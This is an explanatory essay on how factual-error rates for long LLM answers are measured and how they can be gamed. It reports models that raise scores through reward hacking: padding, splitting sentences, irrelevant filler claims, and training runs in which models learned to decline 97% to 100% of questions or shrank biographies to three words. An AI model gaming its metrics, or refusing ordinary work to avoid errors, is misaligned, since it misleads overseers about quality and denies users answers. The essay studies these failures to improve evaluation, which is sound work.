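In a long health answer that includes a drug dose, the dose matters much more than the other claims. Suppose each answer contains 30 claims, including one dose. Model X gets 4% of doses and 2% of other claims wrong, and model Y gets 1% of doses and 6% of other claims wrong. X has a claim-level error rate of 2.1%, compared with 5.8% for Y, and makes about a third as many errors per response. Y is still less harmful if a wrong dose does more than about 39 times as much damage as another error.

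None of the standard units produces the right ranking here. Counting only serious errors helps if the grader can identify them, and OpenAI did this with major errors in its GPT-5 tests. It would be simpler to take the health answers that should have given a dose and report the share that gave a wrong one.

### An overview and a research report

Someone who opens a long encyclopedic overview to look up one thing reads only a small part of it, so the averaged claim-level error rate is the natural measure. This is still true if thousands of people each read a different passage, because the total number of wrong claims they read is the number of claims they read times the error rate.

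Errors are often more common towards the end of a long answer, so a claim-level error rate for the whole text can overstate how many errors someone sees if they read only the introduction. It can understate the errors for someone looking for an obscure detail near the end. Evaluators who expect people to read only part of an answer could report separate rates for the opening and for later sections.

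If a reader checks every claim in a research report and the checking works, few errors lead to harm, and the main burden is time. The table covers the same three systems, on the assumption that reading takes a minute per 200 tokens, checking a claim takes two minutes and correcting an error takes ten.

| Minutes per claim | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Checking | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
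| Correcting | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.84 | 3.00 |

C has the lowest error rate per token but takes the most time to use, because its reader has to get through more words for each claim. The token-level rate would suit an editor who reads a fixed amount of text and counts the errors in it. For someone who has to finish a report, extra words mean more reading time, but dividing errors by tokens makes a wordy system look better. Readers in this example spend most of their time checking claims, so linking each claim to the right page of its source could save them more time than reducing the number of errors.

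### Evidence on belief

The harm model treats belief as a separate factor, and some evidence suggests that belief depends on length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. In their second experiment, 179 participants each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. The model's answer to a question stayed the same, but the explanation was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or absent, leaving only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

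Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't. That is strong evidence of an effect, but it doesn't measure the effect's size.

In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured the probability that a participant rated a right answer higher than a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The probability was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

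If the same is true of long answers in general, errors per response underestimates the harm from a wordy system, because each of its errors is also more believable. But the longer texts in this experiment gave more reasons for one answer, whereas a long overview makes many separate claims, and someone who recognizes one of them as false may start to doubt the rest. The experiment also used models that are now old.

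Later evidence is weaker and mixed. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), adapting a chatbot's answers to the user made the answers 21 words longer, and answer length didn't predict how far participants were persuaded. But 21 words is a small difference, and the answers also changed in other ways. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers of unequal quality, and people didn't always trust the better answer more.

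The largest recent experiment is more about users' belief in answers generally than about the effect of length. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and some versions included a confidence label or sources. The labels and sources had small effects on participants' judgments, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

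Participants were more sceptical of medical answers, whichever label they saw. This suggests that people may believe errors least where the errors are most severe. If so, multiplying average belief by average severity would overestimate the harm.

People's votes between competing answers indirectly suggest how much accuracy affects their judgments. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) scored about 5,000 pairs of long answers on nine qualities and fitted a model to predict which answer people preferred. Coherence had a weight of 0.59, completeness 0.41 and factuality only 0.05. The low weight for factuality may partly reflect noise in the automatic factuality scores, and preferring an answer isn't the same as believing it. Still, the result fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

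### Evidence on reading, checking and acting

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025. Fourteen said they always verified a chatbot's answers, and 39 said they never did. The other 947 did so some of the time, which could mean half of all answers or one in fifty. To check answers, people mostly looked for other information online or reviewed the sources the chatbot provided. About 39% said an important or high-stakes subject made them double-check.

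These are self-reports, and people probably overstate how often they do things they think they should. One of the eight people the researchers interviewed separately said she would click on a source but probably wouldn't check the information if she was in a rush. Logs of how often users open the cited pages would be better evidence, though a click doesn't show that someone compared the page with the claim.

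According to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), earlier work by Kim and colleagues found that an answer's level of detail, consistency and cited sources all influenced whether people checked it and relied on it. A system that writes more detailed answers may therefore change how often users check them, as well as how many errors it makes.

The harm model shouldn't assume that users who check an output will catch every error. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people used retrieved passages or a language model's explanations to judge whether claims were true. When they judged wrongly, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who took longer were hardly more accurate (a correlation of about 0.1).

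There is less evidence about what people do afterwards. In the multiple-choice part of Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, participants saw the model's answer before choosing their own, and they chose the same one 82% of the time, although the models were right only about half the time. When participants chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. But the questions were hard, most participants didn't know the subjects, and their answers had no consequences, so a patient deciding whether to take a drug might behave differently.

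Researchers know least about how much of a long response users read. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues judged one short text at a time, so they presumably read most of it. These experiments don't show whether someone who receives 1,500 words reads all of them, only the first paragraph or only the bullet points. Companies that run chatbots could estimate this from how far users scroll and which passages they copy. Without such data, nobody can say whether errors per response or the claim-level rate better reflects ordinary use.

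Users also disagree about what a single score for an answer means. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees read 85% confidence as the probability that the whole response was correct. Others read it as the share of the response that was accurate, and several switched between interpretations during the interview. For a response with ten independent claims to have an 85% chance of being entirely correct, each claim would need about a 98% chance of being correct. If 85% of the claims were accurate, the response would contain one or two errors.

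### A wrong key fact among correct details

Importance weighting is meant to make the error rate reflect how severe the errors are. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner and colleagues first tested whether ordinary scores change when the most important claim is wrong. They collected 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o write a paragraph in reply to each. GPT-4o then made two altered versions of every reply, one without the most important piece of information and one with that piece falsified.

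One question is which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. The first sentence of the original reply describes him as a leader "of the Apache tribe". The falsified version changes "Apache" to "Sioux" there and keeps the rest, including a later mention of the Chiricahua Apache. The other version omits the first sentence.

The researchers proposed a set of measures called VITAL to detect such changes. A model labels every claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it is true. One VITAL measure is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports, and another is the share of responses with at least one unsupported vital claim. The table gives the results for the 3,000 questions that have a single answer.

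| Version of the reply | All claims supported (FActScore) | Vital claims supported | Replies with an unsupported vital claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.6% | 72.8% | 45.0% |
| Key fact removed | 82.8% | 72.2% | 42.2% |
| Key fact falsified | 76.6% | 48.7% | 89.5% |

Falsifying the answer to the question lowered the ordinary score by 6 points and the VITAL score, which is based on vital claims, by 24. Multiplying the average scores by the average numbers of claims suggests that the change added about 1.3 unsupported claims per reply, nearly all of them vital. The drops differ almost entirely because the ordinary score divides these unsupported claims by 22 claims, while the VITAL score divides them by between four and five.

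The position of errors within a reply also matters. In the falsified replies, only about 60% of the first few claims were supported, and the running score rose as correct details followed. Someone who read only the opening would therefore see a much higher error rate than the rate measured over the whole reply.

The response-level measure is the most sensitive, but it also flags 45% of the original replies. Some of those surely contain real errors in vital claims, but others may be false alarms, since the grader flags a reply if it wrongly rejects even one vital claim. The measures separate the versions less well for open-ended questions, such as biography requests. The share of vital claims supported fell from 82.7% to 75.4%, hardly more than the ordinary score's fall from 83.6% to 78.8%. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of 29 claims in these replies as vital, because no single fact answers the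 question.

The test may make VITAL look better than it is, since GPT-4o both chose the key fact to falsify and later labelled the claims by importance. A more basic limitation is that a claim's importance to the question differs from how much harm it could do if wrong. Someone who asks what a drug treats may get a correct answer followed by a wrong remark about taking it with alcohol, which is peripheral to the question but could do the most harm.

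Wanner and colleagues also tried giving each claim a weight that falls steadily with its rank, but they considered that assumption too strong and left the choice of weights open. In the harm model, a claim's ideal weight is the harm to expect if it is wrong, which is the product of the four factors. Clinicians or lawyers could estimate severity for their fields, even if it remains uncertain whether users will read and believe a claim.

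### What an answer leaves out

A health answer can give the right dose and still omit a dangerous interaction with another drug. All of the error rates considered so far would be zero for that answer. The harm model needs a second sum to cover such cases:

$$\sum_{\text{omitted facts}} P(\text{needed}) \cdot P(\text{not learned elsewhere}) \cdot \text{severity}$$

Omissions are harder to count than errors because they leave no text to grade. In the VITAL experiment, removing the key fact from replies raised the ordinary score very slightly. It also lowered the share of replies with an unsupported vital claim, from 45.0% to 42.2%, because the shorter replies contained fewer vital claims that could be unsupported.

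To find omissions, a grader needs a list of facts that a good answer should contain. In speech recognition, the human transcript serves this purpose, so the word error rate can count deleted words. Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o draw up lists of facts from source documents. For single-answer questions, the original replies covered 52.4% of the vital facts on these lists, and the replies with the key fact removed covered 27.5%. But 54% of the original replies already lacked at least one vital fact, compared with 68% of those with the key fact removed, so a yes-or-no measure of omission separates the two groups poorly.

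Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, built a more detailed version of such a list, in four steps:

1. Retrieve documents about the prompt, for example from Wikipedia or Google Search.
2. Have a model extract short facts from them and merge the duplicates.
3. Have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the prompt and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic.
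4. Check which facts the answer states or clearly implies.

Recall is the share of the listed facts that an answer covers. Importance-aware recall weights each fact by its ratings. If three facts have weights of 2, 1 and 1, an answer that covers only the first has a recall of 33% and an importance-aware recall of 50%.

The researchers tested six models on 183 biographies and on 200 prompts from each of two broader sets, LongFact and LongForm. The models covered the most important facts relatively well but the full list less reliably. This is mildly reassuring, because omitting a minor fact usually does less harm.

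Jafari and colleagues also calculated the claim-to-fact ratio, the number of claims in an answer divided by the number of facts on the list. It helps distinguish a model that covers more facts because it selects them well from one that simply writes more. On LongFact, where the lists averaged 7.4 facts, the two models with the highest recall differed greatly in this ratio.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
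|---|---|---|
| Claims per listed fact | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Claims per answer, calculated from the ratio | 38 | 60 |
| Claims supported | 38.6% | 28.6% |
| Listed facts covered | 42.6% | 44.4% |

Gemini made about 21 more claims per answer but covered only about 0.1 more of the listed facts. Its extra claims may still have been true and useful, because a list of seven facts can't contain everything worth saying.

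The low support scores call for caution. Only 13.3% of the claims in GPT-4o-mini's biographies were supported, while OpenAI found less than 7% of claims wrong in biographies by the larger GPT-4o. The difference between the models is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The retrieved documents probably lacked evidence for many true claims, and the lists of facts came from the same documents. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the models do better on precision than on recall, but three of the six models had higher recall on LongFact.

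Counting omissions also shows why the safest answer is sometimes a longer one. Adding a claim with a probability $p$ of being wrong reduces expected harm if

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,h$$

where $b$ is the benefit to the reader if the claim is right and $h$ is the harm if it is wrong. If a wrong claim does nine times as much damage as a right one does good, the model should include it only when $p$ is below 10%. A warning about a drug interaction may be worth including at a much higher risk of error, because missing a real interaction could be worse than avoiding a harmless combination.

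### Conversations that users flagged

User complaints are another way to find the errors that matter. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users had flagged, and measured both the share of responses with any error and the share that repeated the flagged error.

The first measure counts a response as wrong even if its only mistake is trivial. The second relies on errors that a person read and cared enough to report, which is an advantage over importance labels from a model. The two measures can give different results. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5 mainly in the second measure. The new model may have mainly fixed errors that users notice, or it may have replaced many of the old errors with different ones.

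However, flagged conversations are a poor sample of harmful errors. An error enters the test only if a user notices and reports it. The most harmful errors may be the ones users believe, and users can't flag an error they never discover. Some complaints do come from people who relied on an answer and later found out it was wrong, but a plausible false statement about an obscure medical topic will probably produce fewer complaints than a wrong football score.

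Testing on prompts that users complained about can also favour a new model over the one that received the complaints. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of topics, independently of each other, and users of the old model flag its failures. The old model will fail on all the flagged prompts and the new one on about 10% of them, although the two are equally reliable overall. The bias is smaller if the complaints concern models older than both. OpenAI says only that the complaints came from users of its prior models, so readers can't judge how much of each improvement comes from this effect.

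The test can show whether a new model still makes known mistakes, and under which settings. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol were particularly large at very low reasoning settings. All the test's prompts come from earlier failures, so its results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter an error.

On the same flagged prompts, OpenAI reported a larger improvement for GPT-5.4 per claim than per response. The per-claim result is more relevant to someone who looks up a single fact, and the per-response result is more relevant to someone who needs the entire answer to be right.

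OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the newest of these models, uses an "internal hallucination benchmark" that differs from both flagged-conversation measures. It gives rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark appears to test false statements about the model's own capabilities, because the page also describes Astra as three times less likely to make those, which matches the ratio of the two rates. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI briefly changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% before restoring them. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told her that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without the unit, the prompts and the number of items, a user can't work out what harm a rate of 4.2% would imply.

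## How changes in length can improve each score

Even when a developer publishes the unit and the prompts, a model's error rate can fall because it writes more, less or in shorter sentences, without any gain in knowledge. The table shows how five edits would change the scores of an answer with 400 tokens, 10 sentences and 20 claims, 2 of which are wrong and in different sentences.

| Edit | Errors per 1,000 tokens | Sentences with an error | Claims that are wrong | Number of wrong claims |
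|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Pad the sentences with 100 tokens that make no claims | 4.0 | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Split every sentence in two | 5.0 | 10% | 10% | 2 |
| Add 20 easy true claims in 10 sentences of 20 tokens | 3.3 | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| Leave out 4 doubtful claims (2 sentences, 80 tokens), one of them wrong | 3.1 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 1 |
| Keep a single sentence with 2 safe claims | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

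Padding, splitting sentences and adding easy claims each lower at least one error rate without removing either of the two false statements. Leaving out doubtful claims removes one of them, but also removes three true claims. The single-sentence version gets a perfect score on every measure, but omits 16 of the original's 18 true claims.

The response-level rate falls when answers contain fewer claims. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing an error, and an answer with five has a 23% chance. A model can also give five claims at a time and wait for the user to ask for more. Each of the four replies then has a 23% chance of containing an error, but the whole conversation still has a 64% chance of containing at least one, the expected number of errors is still one, and the user has to ask three more questions.

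A model can also improve its score by refusing prompts. If 64 of 100 answers contain an error and the model declines 20 of the prompts it would have got wrong, 44 flawed answers remain, which is 44% of all prompts or 55% of the answers given.

### Obvious and repeated claims

Researchers have attacked the claim-level rate most directly. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would get perfect factual precision. To see how far such writing could raise the score, they fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and the far weaker GPT-2 from 2019, on sample biographies written badly on purpose. Some samples consisted of obvious facts, and others repeated easy facts in different words.

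They also built a filter, Core, that chooses which claims to check. It starts from a list of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists", and gives each extracted claim a weight of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the estimated probability of the claim given such a statement. Obvious claims therefore get weights near zero. Core then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. Given "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11", it keeps only the second.

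| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than Mistral did when writing normally. GPT-2 did badly with repetition, probably because a model has to produce at least one true fact before it can repeat one.

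In another test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, changed about half of the correct claims into false ones, and then appended obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones, but this never happened when the scoring used Core.

Someone has to write the filter's list of obvious statements for each subject, or have a model write it, and the result depends on other models that judge whether one claim implies another. The filter also lowered the scores of Mistral's normal answers, from 83.4% to 71.3% on medical questions and by 2 to 4 points on other subjects. Some of the medical claims that Core discards may be obvious but still worth including, such as advice to see a doctor if a fever lasts.

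### FActScore's penalty for short answers

Min and colleagues warned in the FActScore paper that a model could raise its score by often declining to answer or by stating fewer facts. The software they released therefore penalizes responses with fewer than 10 facts, and the penalty grows as the number of facts falls. Without such a penalty, as *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, a response whose only fact is correct would score 100%.

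Ten facts is roughly two sentences, so the penalty affects only very short outputs. On the software's page, Min and colleagues list Alpaca 65B with a score of 55.6 and InstructGPT with 52.8. Alpaca gave about 17 facts per biography and InstructGPT about 28, so the penalty has little effect on either score. Multiplying the scores by these counts gives roughly 10 supported facts per biography for Alpaca and 15 for InstructGPT.

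The penalty also counts all facts, including wrong and repeated ones, so a model can avoid it by stating the same safe claim in ten different ways. The penalty doesn't apply to refusals, because the score averages only over the prompts a model answered. The software reports the share of prompts answered, the number of facts per response and the score without the penalty, which together are more informative than the penalty.

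### Recall up to K claims

Most newer graders use a different repair, which Wei and colleagues introduced with SAFE and Song and colleagues adopted for VeriScore. For an answer with $T$ claims, $S$ of them supported, it combines precision with a rough measure of recall:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

$K$ is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. The score is 0 if no claim is supported. *FactCorrector* (2026), a method for repairing factual errors, still defines it this way.

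When $K$ is 20, an answer with 10 claims, 9 of them right, has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.45, so its $F_1@K$ is 0.60. An answer with 40 claims, 20 of them right, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its $F_1@K$ is 0.67. The longer answer scores higher even though it contains 20 wrong claims and the shorter one contains only one.

The algebra shows why. As long as $S$ is no more than $K$, the formula simplifies to

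$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+K}$$

Adding a claim with probability $q$ of being right raises the expected score whenever $q$ is greater than $S/(T+K)$, which is half the current score. The answer that scored 0.60 would gain from any claim with more than a 30% chance of being right. Under the earlier rule for deciding whether a claim is worth including, a 30% threshold means treating a wrong claim as doing less than half as much harm as a right one does good, which few people would accept for a claim about a drug dose.

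Once the answer has $K$ supported claims, recall can't rise any further, so a new claim helps $F_1@K$ only if it is more likely to be right than the average claim already there. A model can therefore raise its score by guessing before it reaches $K$, and by adding easy true claims afterward, as with plain precision.

A model's score also depends on the other models in the test, because Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims that the tested models made in each subject area. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with five values of $K$, each the median of a different group of models. An untrained Llama model scored 0.442 with $K$ = 5 and 0.331 with $K$ = 29. The lowest $K$ came from a group that included five versions of a model that answers in a word or two, which raised the other models' measured recall.

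The order of the models that wrote full answers hardly changed, so the choice of $K$ matters most to someone comparing scores from different papers. Open questions don't come with a list of claims the answer must include, but when a task does, the list provides a better $K$. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives a model such a list, sets $K$ to its length and counts each claim only once.

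### A reproduction of five training methods

Developers also train models to score well on these measures or on similar rewards. In an October 2026 study, Amatya and colleagues tested what such training achieves by reproducing five published methods for making models more factual.

FLAME and FactAlign train on answers that a grader has already scored. FLAME ranks answers to factual prompts by precision, while FactAlign labels an answer as good if its $F_1@100$ is above the model's average. The other methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers during training and receives a numerical reward for each. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer to a short question, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. FactGRPO mainly rewards the share of supported claims in a long answer. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, puts the estimate in the prompt and makes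 the reward depend on it.

The researchers first rebuilt each method, using its original models and data where possible, but could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and graded the long answers with VeriScore. The table gives the results on 490 biographies. In the last two columns, a claim earns credit only if it is both supported and relevant to the prompt.

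| Model | Claims per response | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | $F_1@20$, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

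FAITH has the highest precision and by far the lowest $F_1@K$. Without the relevance condition, its $F_1@K$ is 0.037, compared with 0.370 for the untrained model. It was trained on short questions with short answers, and the average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3. Pooling the claims would make FAITH look even better. About 65% of all its claims had support, compared with 43% for the untrained model.

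KnowRL, by contrast, made more claims than any other model but had fewer of them supported than the untrained model did. Amatya and colleagues attribute this to a reward that was designed for short questions and mostly stops working on long answers.

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. FAITH had higher precision on relevant claims because its answers were very short, and FactGRPO gained 0.017 in $F_1@20$ on relevant claims. FactGRPO's gain is fragile, since it was no longer significant when the researchers added the final FactGRPO model to the group that determines $K$, which raised the median from 20 to 23.

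One of the original models showed a real improvement that no change in length could have produced. FactAlign's published model, which its developers built on a different version of Llama, made about as many claims on 190 prompts as the model it was trained from (45 compared with 46), but it made 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones.

The results were worse when Amatya and colleagues retrained FactAlign on a small Google model, leaving out part of the original training data. Answers shrank from 705 to 593 words but contained more claims, because the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. This fits the incentive in $F_1@100$, since at the model's starting score of 0.43, a claim with a little over a 21% chance of being right is worth adding.

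The five methods may still work despite these results. Amatya and colleagues ran each method once, on one fairly small model, and updated only a small set of added parameters. They gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published training, which is a weak test of the published model's increase in precision on biographies from 25.9% to 47.1%. They also omitted FAITH's final stage, which corrects answers using retrieved documents. The study gives much stronger evidence about the scores and rewards, since those can be examined without any training.

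### Filler claims

FactGRPO's main reward for an answer with $T$ claims, $S$ of them supported, is $S/(1+T)$. Its designers added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. Writing $S$ as $PT$, where $P$ is the precision, gives

$$\frac{S}{1+T} = P \cdot \frac{T}{1+T}$$

The fraction $T/(1+T)$ grows with the number of claims, $T$, so a longer answer gets a higher reward at the same precision. With 80% of claims supported, the reward is 0.67 for 5 claims, 0.76 for 20 and 0.78 for 40. The effect is small for answers of ordinary length.

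Adding easy claims has a much bigger effect, because the reward doesn't depend on what a claim is about. A biography with 25 claims and a precision of 34%, close to FactGRPO's averages, gets a reward of about 0.33. Adding ten true statements about something else would raise it to 0.51.

A filler claim is true but doesn't help answer the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, an early version of the retrained FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the soil and the climate. This response received a factuality reward of 0.93. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and received 0.84. FactGRPO's full reward includes a relevance bonus, but in this reproduction the bonus was at most 0.1, too small to outweigh the reward for filler.

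It is less clear whether the training taught the model to write filler. Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in 36% to 46% of the biographies from models that wrote full answers, and FactGRPO had the lowest rate. It also wrote slightly fewer claims than the untrained model. The reward favors filler, and longer training might well have produced more of it, but there was no visible increase after 400 steps.

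Filler may also be typical of smaller models asked about obscure names. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that they found no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they graded, and attributed this to how well current models follow instructions.

Filtering for relevance lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on the biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions. These drops are roughly what we would expect if irrelevant claims stay in the denominator and count as failures. Under that rule, filler lowers the score, which removes the incentive to add it.

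But the filter removes some claims it should keep, so the true drops are probably smaller. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims, the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Song and colleagues also criticized SAFE's relevance check for removing claims worth verifying.

A relevance filter and a filter for obvious or repeated claims remove different things. The facts about the Shaolin Temple were specific and appeared once, so a test of informativeness alone would keep them. A relevance filter alone can let through near-repetitions, such as the two claims in one biography that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, both of which VeriScore counted. Jiang and colleagues combined the two checks by multiplying each claim's weight by a yes-or-no relevance judgment.

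### Responses without claims

On the general instructions, FAITH's precision is 10.1% if responses without claims count as 0 and 78.1% if the evaluator leaves them out. These figures imply that about 13% of the responses contained a claim. If the others counted as fully correct, the precision would be about 97%.

A score can count an empty answer as correct. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a reward for truthful claims. One gives 0 to an answer with no claims. The other scores only the claims that aren't already on a checklist of verified facts, and gives the full reward of 1 if there are no such claims. That makes sense for an answer that keeps to the checklist, since it has added nothing doubtful, but an empty answer would also get 1. The method therefore needs a separate reward for covering the checklist, which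 it includes.

No single precision value for an answer without claims is right for every prompt, because such an answer is a failure when someone asks for a biography but normal when someone asks for a poem. Evaluators can avoid choosing a value by reporting the share of answers without claims alongside the precision of the rest.

### Tuning answers to a length penalty

Some benchmarks subtract points for long answers, as HealthBench Professional does above 2,000 characters. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe tuning a medical system to this penalty. They told the components that write and check the final answer to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler phrases but never drug doses, time limits or warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score rose from 0.6166 to 0.6272.

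The penalty is 0.0000294 per character, so cutting 1,594 characters should have raised the score by about 0.047. It rose by only 0.011, so the quality score before the penalty probably fell by about 0.036, despite the instruction to keep the content. With a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score fell from 0.6771 to 0.6585, which also suggests a loss of quality. (A footnote in the paper reverses these two figures, but the results table and abstract both give them in this order.) Both score changes are smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.023 that Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate, so it's hard to say whether the shorter answers were better or worse overall.

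The system's own results also suggest that the shortest text doesn't necessarily score best under a length penalty. Answers under 2,000 characters scored worst, averaging 0.47, because they left out details that the physicians' criteria called for. Answers of 4,000 to 5,000 characters scored 0.71.

### Gaming, training pressure and changes of style

A developer who trains GPT-2 to recite obvious facts is gaming the score. Nobody has shown that a company has done this with a released model. Filters such as Core would help prevent it, as would keeping the exact grading rules private.

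Training pressure is more common and can occur without anyone intending it. A model produces many kinds of answer during training, and the kinds that the reward favours become more frequent. Under KnowRL's reward, for example, a model with a probability $p$ of answering correctly earns $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ points on average for attempting a question and 1 point for declining, so declining earns more on average whenever $p$ is below two thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of the time. The incentive doesn't always have this effect, since in a fifth run, with a lower learning rate and a preliminary stage of ordinary training, the model declined only 0.2% of the time.

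Li and colleagues saw a milder form of the same effect in models they trained with FActScore as the reward, which consistently gained precision by covering fewer facts. To counter this, they sample eight answers from the original model, keep the claims that Wikipedia supports, and reward the trained model for covering them. Those claims can include only facts the original model could already state, so the reward does more to keep the model from dropping facts than to encourage new ones.

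Training a model to give shorter answers doesn't guarantee a better claim-level error rate. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) trains a model to prefer answers whose claims recur across many of its own attempts. When the researchers instead trained it to prefer the shortest answers, it made very few claims and its precision was poor. When they removed the penalty for claims that didn't recur, training favoured longer answers.

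Developers may also change a model's style for good reasons, such as users finding it too wordy or wanting more detail. GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer than its predecessor, which made it look worse on the response-level rate and hid most of its per-claim improvement. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's shorter answers fall somewhere between a style change and gaming. A busy doctor may well prefer them, but the benchmark's penalty determined how short they became.

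An error rate doesn't show why the length of a model's outputs changed. Developers can guard against training pressure by evaluating the model with a measure they didn't train on. Readers mostly need the number of claims, the number of supported claims and the share of refusals, which they can interpret without guessing at a motive.

### Is leaving out doubtful claims what users want?

A careful person would leave out what they are unsure of, so it may be unfair to call it manipulation when a model does the same. One of the reproduction study's examples supports this objection more than Amatya and colleagues suggest.

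Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL's published model on 500 short factual questions. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published gain. But that figure leaves out refusals, which rose from 10% to 93% of the questions. The number of right answers fell from 9 to 2. The researchers treat the gain as an artefact of the measure, which is correct if accuracy is meant to show what the model knows.

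Counting the wrong answers gives a different impression. The original model answered about 449 questions and got 440 wrong, while the trained one answered about 35 and got 33 wrong. Users of the trained model would get 7 fewer right answers and 407 fewer wrong ones. That is better for users unless a right answer does at least about 58 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. The accuracy score is a poor way to show this benefit, because 35 answers with only 2 right are too few to estimate the trained model's accuracy reliably.

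The objection is weaker for long answers. A user can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but a biography that skips its subject's later career looks complete, and so does a list of side effects that omits the uncertain ones. A model that silently drops a doubtful point gets the same claim-level score as one that says it isn't sure about the point, although only the second gives the user a reason to check.

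Whether a shorter output is better also depends on how important the omitted claims are. Suppose a model is 98% reliable on 15 of its claims and 60% reliable on another 5. Leaving out those 5 lowers the expected number of wrong claims from 2.3 to 0.3 and the error rate from 11.5% to 2%, but it also removes three true claims on average. Most readers would prefer the shorter output if the omitted claims were minor dates, but not if one was a drug-interaction warning.

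The objection justifies only omission, not padding, splitting sentences or explaining soil and climate to someone who asked about Diego Suarez. Even omission can go too far, since FAITH's three-word biographies avoid nearly every doubtful claim by leaving out nearly everything.

### Companion figures

A second number usually reveals a length change that the score alone would hide.

| Score | Cheapest length change | Companion figure that exposes it |
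|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 tokens | pad the text with words that make no claims | claims per 1,000 tokens |
| Sentence-level error rate | split long sentences | claims per sentence |
| Claim-level error rate | add obvious, repeated or irrelevant true claims | wrong claims per response, and the number of distinct, relevant claims |
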